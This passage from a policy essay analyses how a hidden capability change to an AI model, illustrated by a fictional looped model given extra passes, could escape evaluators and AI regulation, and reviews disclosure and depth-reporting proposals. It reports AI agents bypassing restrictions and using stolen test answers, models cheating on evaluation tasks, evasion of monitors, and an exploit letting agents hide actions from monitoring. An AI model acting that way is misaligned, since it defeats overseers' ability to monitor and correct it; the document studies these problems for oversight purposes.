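The researchers settled on a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. A reader objected that they had no evidence for the imaginary zeros. The researchers replied that the curve meant little without any tasks that Astra failed, and that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles. Their assumption seems reasonable, but the 19-minute estimate depends heavily on it. The task length at which Astra would succeed 80% of the time changed much less, from 1 minute with the real results to 1.5 minutes with the imaginary ones added. A measure like that, which falls within the range of the actual tasks, would be better for detecting a change.

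Nobody can reliably convert these times into a number of layers. In the experiments on open models, 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubled time horizon, but the experiments had several confounders, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*. Deeper models usually also have more weights, and often more training data, which could account for some of the improvement. The number of layers is even less closely tied to how dangerous a model is. The same post cites a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage.

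Small changes to the prompt can also affect a model's score. In the study that produced the time estimate, adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points, although the model still wrote no reasoning. A tester who changed the prompt between March and April could mistake that effect for a change to the model.

### Inside the company

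An assessor with access to the fictional company's systems could find the extra passes in minutes. The model's configuration would show four passes instead of two, and the training records would show the fine-tuning run and how many passes it used. With the layer count and a few other details, the assessor could also calculate the model's NLS depth, but not how much the model had improved.

Outside evaluators already report to some extent on whether a model's design or training has changed. In a post about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that the model had no risk-critical changes to its architecture or training incentives, and that its performance on software tasks was in line with the trend. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Readers couldn't check the statement about architecture, but it gave them information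 they couldn't have got from test scores.

The assessor can find out what a change did by testing saved versions of the model from before and after it. For the sixty-layer model, this means running each set of weights with each number of passes. The scores here are invented.

| | Two passes | Four passes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before fine-tuning | 60% | 54% |
| Weights after fine-tuning | 61% | 72% |

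In this example, fine-tuning alone raises the score by 1 point and extra passes alone lower it by 6, but together they raise it by 12. An assessor who had tried four passes only on the old weights would have concluded that the model had no unused capability. The assessor should also try six and eight passes on the new weights, since the company could next increase the number of passes again.

Testing intermediate versions during a long training run can give earlier warning, but only if the assessor runs them with enough passes for the improvement to show.

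### What compute records show

Assessors could also add up the company's chip use and check whether it matches the training runs the company has described. Suppose the fictional company trained its model with 10²⁶ operations on 30,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run would have taken about 96 days. A run that long would be very hard to leave out of the records or to explain as something else.

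If the later fine-tuning run used 0.1% as much compute, the same chips could finish it in about 2 hours and 20 minutes. It would look like one of the many experiments a large AI company runs. Even if the assessors could account for all but 1% of the compute from the original run, the missing 1% would be enough for ten such runs. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning runs of about this size sometimes improved a model as much as increasing its training compute at least tenfold would have. Assessors could therefore use compute records to find another large pre-training run, but would easily miss a change that needed little compute.

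Records of how the company runs its models could be more useful here. Four passes take roughly twice as much computation per token as two, so the chip time per million tokens would about double. Customers might notice slower replies or higher prices, although the company could hide the slowdown, even unintentionally, by using more chips. More efficient software or a different mix of requests could also obscure the increase in chip time. If only the company's own researchers used four passes, their share of total use might be too small to detect.

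### Weak tests and noisy scores

Good access doesn't guarantee a usable measurement. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final model, a "railfree" version, the original chain of thought and a guide to OpenAI's harness. It ran the model on its usual set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts, and R&D World reported all three resulting figures.

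| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model. The 71-hour estimate also had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. With that much uncertainty, a hidden change that doubled Sol's time horizon could go undetected. Applying the same rule to the versions before and after the change would reduce the uncertainty, unless the change also made the model cheat more or less often.

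Weak elicitation causes a different problem, because it can give a tester a precise score that is much too low. In its 2024 report on GPT-4 agents, METR concluded that slightly different prompts or scaffolding could easily make an agent perform worse by accident. METR gave its agents 500,000 tokens for each task, at least ten times what an efficient solution should need, and found that their performance had levelled off by then. This showed that more tokens would not help, but better tools or examples still might.

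Weak elicitation can also hide a change entirely. In the model that Geiping and colleagues trained, extra loops stopped helping much sooner when the prompt contained no solved examples. If the testers of the sixty-layer model left out solved examples in both March and April, they might get the same score twice. A model or its developer might also conceal an ability, so a low score alone doesn't prove that the ability is missing.

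### When developers test again

Outsiders who have no right to test a model whenever they like depend on the developer to decide when earlier test results are out of date. Developers' safety frameworks have tied new evaluations to growth in compute, to the passage of time, or to a judgement that something important has changed. These frameworks change often, so the rules that apply depend on the date.

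The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute in risk-relevant areas, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed for new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set no compute multiple, but covered new frontier models, significant changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model, and incremental updates that brought unexpectedly large capability gains.

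Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra compute, much like the compute-equivalent gain. If the fictional company's change had a gain of 5 in the relevant areas, the company would have to test again under Anthropic's 2024 figure but not under Google DeepMind's. But the company can't know the gain is 5 until it has tested the model. OpenAI's rule for incremental updates has the same problem, because someone has to measure a gain before calling it unexpectedly large.

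A deadline avoids this problem, but the fictional company could run its model at four passes for months before the deadline arrived. A rule requiring new tests after any increase in the number of passes would apply on the first day and need no measurement. But it would work only for looped models, and whoever wrote it would have to think of a similar rule for every other important change that is easy to make.

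## Which changes must developers report to regulators?

Developers can drop a promise to retest a model after a change by rewriting their own safety frameworks, but a legal requirement is harder to avoid. By December 2026, the European Union and three US states had passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report on those models. The US federal government had a voluntary scheme, and a bill was pending in Congress.

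Suppose the fictional company trained its sixty-layer model with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations, sells it in Europe and across the United States, and has revenue of $10 billion a year. In December 2026, it does the short fine-tuning run, using 0.1% as much compute as the original training, and moves its customers from two passes to four. In a second version of this example, only the company's own researchers get four passes, and customers stay at two.

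### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the EU) if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The fictional model would have passed 10²⁵ about ten days into its 96-day training run. The company must have known this in advance, so it should have sent its notice long before December.

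The developer doesn't owe a second notice. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats anything a developer does to its own model after the large pre-training run, whether before or after release, as part of the same model's life. This is mostly sensible, because the duties that came with the original notice continue to apply to the altered model. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did. The fictional fine-tuning run would be more than 300 times too small to meet that threshold.

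The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the architecture, the number of weights, the training methods, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. On a fair reading, the company would have to add the fine-tuning run and the move to four passes. But the AI Office would see these additions only if it asked for the documentation, and it would have no particular reason to ask. The recommended length on the standard form is about 20 words for architecture, so the whole entry might be "a looped transformer".

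The EU's Code of Practice (2025) comes much closer to covering the change. This voluntary document explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Companies that sign it give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include further post-training, access to new tools and more compute at run time. The sixty-layer model has had both extra post-training and extra run-time compute. A developer that deliberately makes and releases such a change must finish the new risk assessment before customers get the change. It should then send the AI Office the updated report within five business days.

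If the fictional company has signed the Code, it should therefore reassess the four-pass model before the December switch and tell the AI Office what changed. It could argue that the change wasn't material, but that would be awkward because its engineers added the passes to get better answers. Still, they may have measured the improvement only in mathematics. The Code also partly addresses this problem: signatories should choose trigger points in advance for lighter rounds of testing. Run-time compute is one of the suggested triggers, but the company can decide whether to use it.

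Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. A company that doesn't sign still has to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it has to find another way to convince the Commission that it has done so.

It is less clear how the Act applies if only the company's researchers use the four-pass version. The sixty-layer model is already on the European market, so the company's duty to assess that model's risks plausibly extends to the four-pass version. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Act's duties cover a wholly new model that the company never releases. The Act exempts research and development before release, and its preamble also exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes. But the preamble adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

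The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, including through access to its source code, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the fictional company, 3% is $300 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

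Under the EU AI Act, a developer can't withhold documentation just because it contains a trade secret. Officials must keep trade secrets and source code confidential and request only what they strictly need. The Commission can also share confidential material with countries outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the United States should use this provision, since European officials may soon know things about American models that American officials don't.

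### "Substantially modified" models in California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois added a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, so a small run like the fictional company's could push a model that was just below the threshold over it.

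SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. According to the National Law Review, the report must include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer, one with revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say what part outside evaluators played. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

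The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to report. Two companies could therefore make the same change and only one would have to report it. If the fictional company's framework counts new training runs above some size as substantial, a 0.1% run and a changed setting probably won't qualify. If the framework refers to capability, the company again has to test first.

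Even a dutiful company wouldn't have to say much about the change itself. Its report might say only that a new version came out on a certain date and that the company still considered the risk acceptable. Nothing on the list requires the company to mention four passes. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that companies may also redact trade secrets. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of the fictional company's annual revenue and would probably matter less to it than the embarrassment.

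SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that left a model's old risk summary on its website, knowing that the model had since changed, might be in breach. This prohibition seems more promising than the reporting rule for dealing with the sixty-layer model, but enforcing it would require someone to find out what the company knew.

New York will receive incident reports and risk summaries through an office in its Department of Financial Services. Of the three states, only Illinois requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An auditor with enough access could find the extra passes even if the company had decided it didn't have to report them.

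### Internal use

SB 53 places only a light requirement on models that stay inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. If the fictional company gives four passes only to its researchers in December and assesses the risk, the state should receive a summary by about March.

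Because of the word "any", a company that hasn't assessed the four-pass version has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring companies to report on risk assessments, without setting a minimum standard for them, rewards companies for skipping the assessments or doing them badly. Large developers in California must still publish frameworks describing how they manage the risks of internal use, and must follow them. They can't ignore the subject altogether, but they could choose to assess their models once a year while changing them every month.

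Arnold and Llerena think laws should focus on the models companies run internally rather than on release. Developers are usually the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and they may switch off safeguards for testing. They also use these models to build the next ones. A rule that applies only from release therefore starts late, possibly after the period of greatest risk.

### When is something an incident?

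Changing a model is not in itself an incident, but the incident-reporting rules might bring the change to light if the four-pass model did something alarming. It therefore matters how serious an event must be before those rules apply.

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena count four kinds, three of which require actual harm. If someone stole the weights of the sixty-layer model, for example, the company would have to file an incident report only if the theft led to death or injury. The other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

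Arnold and Llerena test this definition on the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents had bypassed their restrictions and used stolen answers in a test, which might be deception or just solving the task by every available means. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception, so the exclusion for evaluations arguably doesn't apply. The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Nobody was hurt, the financial damage was limited, and almost any gain in capability could be said to raise catastrophic risk somewhat. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach.

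The explanation for this striking result is persuasive. Under the law, whether a developer must report depends on whether the model was deceptive and whether the danger has grown, but an official can often tell only after seeing details that the report is supposed to provide.

California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, and New York will give them 72 hours. The report must include little more than the date, a short description and why the event counts as an incident. A report on the sixty-layer model could accurately describe a break-in without mentioning that the company had doubled the number of passes a week earlier.

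### The voluntary federal review

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for a ruling on a model they are still building. If it qualifies, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence or approval process.

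The fictional company would therefore not have to report anything to the federal government in December. A careful company might still ask the NSA to look at the four-pass version. If the extra passes had made the model much better at biology but no better at hacking, the benchmark wouldn't detect the improvement.

The administration finished a framework for these reviews in early August and presented it to the leading AI companies at the White House. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials did not plan to publish it. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but a source told Nolan that it does not clearly define either term. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, which helps reviewers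 test what customers will get on the first day. The review would not cover a later change, such as a model reviewed at two passes moving to four in December, unless the framework also applies to updates, which the published accounts don't mention.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants stricter rules, complained that a rulebook can't protect the public if only the companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes such rules, called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. Both complaints are hard to answer while the rules are secret. A developer that hasn't seen the rules also can't tell whether they would cover its own update.

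The most detailed criticism of the order's scope comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. *Under the Radar* argues that the order misses "undisclosed models", which companies have finished training but use only internally. It estimates that in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of the best public models. The order provides 30 days of access before a planned release, so that access may never begin for a model with no planned release. The order also lets developers ask about models under development, but it is unclear whether or when this would involve testing.

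The institute cites a similar gap in export controls. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent a letter restricting foreign access to two named Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some reports suggest that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month and was not subject to the restrictions. The department has since lifted them. A rule that covers models by name can miss a stronger model with a new name. The sixty-layer model has the opposite problem, because the company gives a stronger configuration the old name.

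The America First Policy Institute wants the government to learn of any system, at any stage of development, that matches or beats the company's best on the classified benchmark. This would cover the quieter version of the story if the four-pass model were better at hacking and the company ran the benchmark on it, even though the company considers it just an internal setting.

Officials appear to be considering internal use, since a developer's staff would reportedly have only limited access to a model during a review. But this limit would apply only to models the company has already chosen to submit.

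### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and turn much of what the states require into federal law. It uses the same compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Like SB 53, the bill requires a public report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, but it also tries to define a substantial modification, as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a risk assessment necessary. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. Moving every customer to four passes is arguably a significant change in deployment, but it isn't much like the examples, and the company would say that customers are using the same product. The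 Under Secretary would have 180 days to write more precise criteria, and whether the developer had to report the change to the sixty-layer model would depend almost entirely on those criteria.

The bill is stronger on incidents and internal use. Loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, and so would unauthorised access to the weights. Developers would have 72 hours to report either. Under that definition, it would be hard to argue that the Hugging Face breach didn't count. Large developers would send the Under Secretary summaries of internal risk assessments every three months, much as in California. When they redacted a public report, they would also have to send the Under Secretary the full text, whereas in California the company keeps the original.

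Outside verification is probably its most useful provision for hidden changes. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The fictional company could well be that large. The organisation would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would assess the company's risk management, including for internal use, and report at least every six months. It could read the configuration file directly, but it would have to think to look, and the company could make the change the day after a visit.

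The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold to reflect more efficient training, but not lower it. This is odd because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If it falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028, and will fall outside the bill despite having the same abilities. This limit protects small companies from an agency that wants to expand, which may be its purpose, but it makes the law less likely to keep up with hidden improvements.

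The bill was in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), but its prospects changed after the Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would reportedly widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help to build new models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explicitly states that the original would have overridden the three state laws. The rewrite would let states keep stricter rules. Trahan had released only a summary of the rewrite by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January has to start again,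 so neither version is likely to bind anyone soon.

A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days and to be able to shut their systems down. It covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, which apparently prompted the bill. The bill might well not have covered that breach, because it began in a test with an unreleased model.

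The state laws still stand for now. The administration has tried to override state AI rules with an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

### Would the law protect an employee who spoke up?

Suppose an employee of the fictional company thinks the four-pass model is dangerous, but the company has broken no law. Most whistleblower rules protect people who report violations, so they wouldn't help her much.

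SB 53 protects staff who report either a violation of the law or a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The danger doesn't have to be illegal, but it must be specific and substantial, and the employee must have reasonable cause to believe it exists. The protections cover only people whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

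A safety tester who found that the four-pass model could plan an attack on a power grid, and told the state's attorney general, would have a strong claim to protection. An engineer who changed the setting and reported his concern that the model's chain of thought was becoming less informative would have a weak claim, because assessing such risks isn't his job and a gradual loss of monitorability is hard to present as a specific danger to more than 50 people. He may still be the only person who knows about the change and is worried by it.

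New York's general labour law protects any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It might cover the engineer if he could show that the danger was specific enough. In Europe, whistleblower protection covers people who report breaches of the AI Act. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks, even if there has been no breach.

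Federal proposals for whistleblower protection have been narrower. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, protected only reports of violations of federal law, according to DLA Piper. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no whistleblower section. A separate proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also protect reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, but Congress has not passed it.

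The laws that protect reports to officials or managers don't generally protect conversations with outside researchers. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect an employee who described a risky design to an outside expert to find out whether her worry was justified. This gap matters because she may need expert advice to work out whether she has reasonable cause to make a report.

### The case against wider duties

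Companies object to the cost of reporting, but the figures they offer are little help in estimating what a $10 billion company would spend to write a few pages when it changes its best model. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which assumes that AI would be adopted faster without those laws. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025.

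The volume of reports is a better objection. AI companies adjust their models constantly. If ten teams at one company each reported one change a week, a regulator would receive 520 reports a year from that company, and the one about four passes would look much like the others. A workable duty has to be limited to important changes, and so far every way of limiting it leaves the developer to make the first judgement about what is important. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports, which would cost less and wouldn't push companies to rush an assessment before a launch. A quarterly report might suit the sixty-layer model quite well, though the regulator could learn of the change up to three months late.

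Reports can also leak. RAND's workshop participants thought a valuable method might fit into a few sentences, and a state emergency office is unlikely to protect them as well as the company does. The FRONTIER Act would put unredacted reports from every leading developer in one federal office, which would become an obvious target for foreign spies. The risk of leaks is a good reason to leave the method out of a report, but a much weaker reason not to report at all.

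Arnold and Llerena favour wider duties, but they concede that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. Some state laws also restrict officials from passing on what they learn about internal use, so a report could reach an Illinois agency that can't interpret it and can't give it to anyone who can. Developers would then do the work of reporting for very little benefit. This is mainly a reason to change who receives the reports, because the federal government would still need developers to write them.

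### What sets off a duty

The table shows what makes each regime apply or requires a developer to report. Only the regimes in the first two rows are binding, because companies sign the Code by choice, the executive order is voluntary, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

| Regime | Compute | Release | Incident | Capability | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Serious incidents | The Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold | No, but the developer must document it |
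| California, New York and Illinois | Above 10²⁶ operations | New or substantially modified models | Mostly after actual harm | No, unless the developer's own framework uses it | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Follows the Act | Yes | Serious incidents | Material changes, including from post-training or run-time compute | No, but the model report describes it |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Access before release | No | Classified hacking benchmark | No |
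| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Above 10²⁶ operations | New or substantially modified models | Includes loss of control without harm | Only through risk assessments | No |

Laws most often use compute to decide which developers they cover, but compute is a weak signal that a model has changed, because a small training run can add a lot of capability. Reporting triggers based on capability fit the sixty-layer model best, but they all depend on someone having tested it at four passes. No jurisdiction requires a report for a change in architecture alone. The EU comes closest, since its technical file would record the extra passes, but an official would see the file only if they already knew to ask for it.

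## How could a developer report a change without revealing the method?

The company that moved its sixty-layer model from two passes to four could report the effect to a regulator, for example that the model now solves 72% of a set of tasks instead of 60%. It could also describe the method, meaning the fine-tuning run, its examples and the extra passes.

Knowing the effect of a change, without the method, is enough for many decisions that rest on evaluations. Safety frameworks tie safeguards to levels of capability, so anyone who knows a model's new score can check whether it has passed a threshold. Similarly, an electricity company needs to know that AI models can now find flaws in its control software, but it does not need training details such as the learning rate.

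A score alone doesn't show whether more passes would help further, whether the model's chain of thought has become less informative, or how cheaply someone else could make the same change.

The company could largely answer these questions without revealing the method, for example by giving the depth of the model, the cost of the change and the results at higher settings. A useful report would therefore describe the effect and include a few such facts, and the company would have to decide who sees each one.

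### From finder to defender

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues set out who should hear about a dangerous new capability, and in what order. Dual-use capabilities, such as finding software flaws automatically, can do serious harm but may also help with defence. They refined the scheme through interviews with 66 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and other organisations.

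The process starts with a finder, who could be one of the developer's own testers, a contractor such as METR, a government evaluator or an independent researcher. The finder reports to a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government, which sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders. A defender is anyone who can reduce the harm, such as the agency responsible for the power grid, a company that makes DNA to order, or the developer itself, which can restrict access to the model. The public hears last, because defenders have the most time to act while attackers don't know that the capability exists and can't get a model that has it.

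In one of their fictional scenarios, a developer finds during training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council. The developer tightens its security. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws in infrastructure so that people can repair them. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

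The developer never has to explain how the model improved, and CISA needs only enough access to repeat the test. But the good outcome depends on a full year's lead and fairly quick repairs. DeepSeek published its method for building a reasoning model about four months after OpenAI released o1, and a lead that short could leave much of the infrastructure unrepaired.

Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or up to about 67 per person. They expected the system to work best for large, sudden jumps in capability. To follow gradual improvements, including those from post-training, the government would need to expand it into something closer to continuous monitoring.

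Their plan built on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Companies could still report voluntarily. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest written agreements in which the government promises to keep the information confidential and not to use it in antitrust cases. This could help because, they say, companies might stay silent out of fears about trade secrets and regulatory liability.

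### Where the comparison with software flaws fails

O'Brien and colleagues loosely modelled their scheme on the way security researchers disclose software flaws, which gives the software's maker time to release a patch before the details become public. The delay can end once the patch is released, because the details are then nearly useless to attackers.

A training method cannot be patched. Once engineers know how to make extra passes useful, they can't make that knowledge harmless elsewhere by changing their own model. Defenders can only repair the systems that an improved model might attack, and there may be thousands of them. The company could set a date for publishing the effect, based on when the most urgent repairs should be finished. Choosing a date for publishing the method is much harder, except perhaps when others have already found it.

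The incentives also differ from those for reporting software flaws. An outside researcher who finds a software flaw can threaten to publish it if the maker does nothing. But the developer is usually the one who discovers a training method, and it profits from the improved model and possibly from staying silent, while outsiders don't know enough to set a deadline.

The comparison works better for flaws in a developer's safeguards. In a pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research discovered an exploit that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards before the evaluators announced them in October, although the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The public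 learned what the flaw could do but did not get a working exploit.

### Publishing a depth figure

On 10 September 2026, nine days after the news story about Astra's design, Redwood Research proposed a measure of a model's design that companies could publish without describing the design itself. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* asks companies to report opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through readable text. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Ideally, a company would report the greatest depth among the covered models in more than trivial use, and the depth of the models its staff use most.

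Redwood Research also wants companies to publish how they calculate depth, apply the same method to open models, and perhaps report their own figures as multiples of an open model's depth. By Redwood's NLS measure, Gemma3-1B, a small open model from Google, has a depth of 1,954. The sixty-layer model has a depth of 11,160 with two passes and 22,320 with four, so the company would report about 5.7 times Gemma's depth before the change and 11.4 times after.

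A rival would learn little from either figure alone, because a depth of 22,320 could come from 240 layers used once, 120 used twice or 60 used four times. But a rival who saw the figure double under the same product name would probably guess that the model was looped, since developers can't easily double the depth of an ordinary model without a lot of new training. The company could hide this by publishing only the greatest depth across all its models, but outsiders would then not know which product had changed.

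Safety researchers who saw the depth figure double would have good reason to test the model again without visible reasoning. They still wouldn't know whether it had become more capable. A gain from better reinforcement learning might not affect the figure at all. The figure can also miss some ways of hiding information, such as when AI agents communicate without readable text by sharing parts of their caches, which adds very little depth. A shallow model might also inherit some dangers from a deep one whose outputs it trained on, so Redwood Research suggests that companies disclose when they train models this way.

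For these reasons, Redwood Research wants other evidence too. A company could compare how much a new method improves a model's score without written reasoning with how much it improves the overall score. An unusually large gain without written reasoning would suggest that the method mainly improves the model's unobserved reasoning. Companies could also prompt or fine-tune a model to carry out a forbidden task while hiding it from a monitor. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months and after any large increase in depth.

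### The depth in use and the depth within reach

Redwood Research expects the greatest depth used in practice to be the most important figure, but says the greatest depth a company could readily reach with good performance would also be informative. This second figure deserves more weight when the worry is a hidden capability change. In November, the fictional company could truthfully report a depth of 11,160 even though one short fine-tuning run would raise it to 22,320.

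The depth within reach is harder to define. The engineers could set the sixty-layer model to 50 passes, for a depth of 279,000, but it might produce nonsense. A workable definition would have to limit the effort spent on reaching a depth and require that the model benefit from it. For instance, the company could report the greatest depth at which the model's scores still improve after fine-tuning with up to 1% of the original training compute. Finding that depth would require experiments, which might lead the company to an improvement it would otherwise have missed.

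A company could also try to make its figure look low. It might encode a model's hidden states as strings of ordinary words and count them as readable text, but the definition of NLS depth rules this out. It might find a mathematical shortcut that makes its own model look shallower, so Redwood Research wants companies to apply any such shortcut to the open models too. Simpler tricks would be harder to stop, such as reducing the number of passes before reporting or claiming that hardly anyone uses the company's deepest model.

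Someone outside the company therefore has to check the figure. Redwood Research thinks the checker might not need to see the architecture, and that interviews with staff and a way for employees to report a false figure could be enough. This would be cheap and would keep the design secret, but it works only if employees feel free to speak, and the dismissals at OpenAI three weeks later may have made them less willing to do so.

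No leading developer appears to have adopted Redwood Research's full proposal, though some have done part of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind devised the original measure and published figures for Gemma 3, but anyone can already inspect those models. Jakub Pachocki said that OpenAI's models were within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, but his statement came without a method or an outside check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until other methods offer similar insight. A developer could follow this design advice without publishing any figures.

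### Assessors inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access comparable to that of a developer's staff. The evaluator can study a method in private and publish only conclusions about the risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) gives this as the company's reason for giving METR this kind of access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

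The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two arrangements at OpenAI. The details come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, The Straits Times, and the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Arrangement | Assessors | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto over findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
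| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | One person each, accompanied on site | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the assessors could not independently disclose the redactions |
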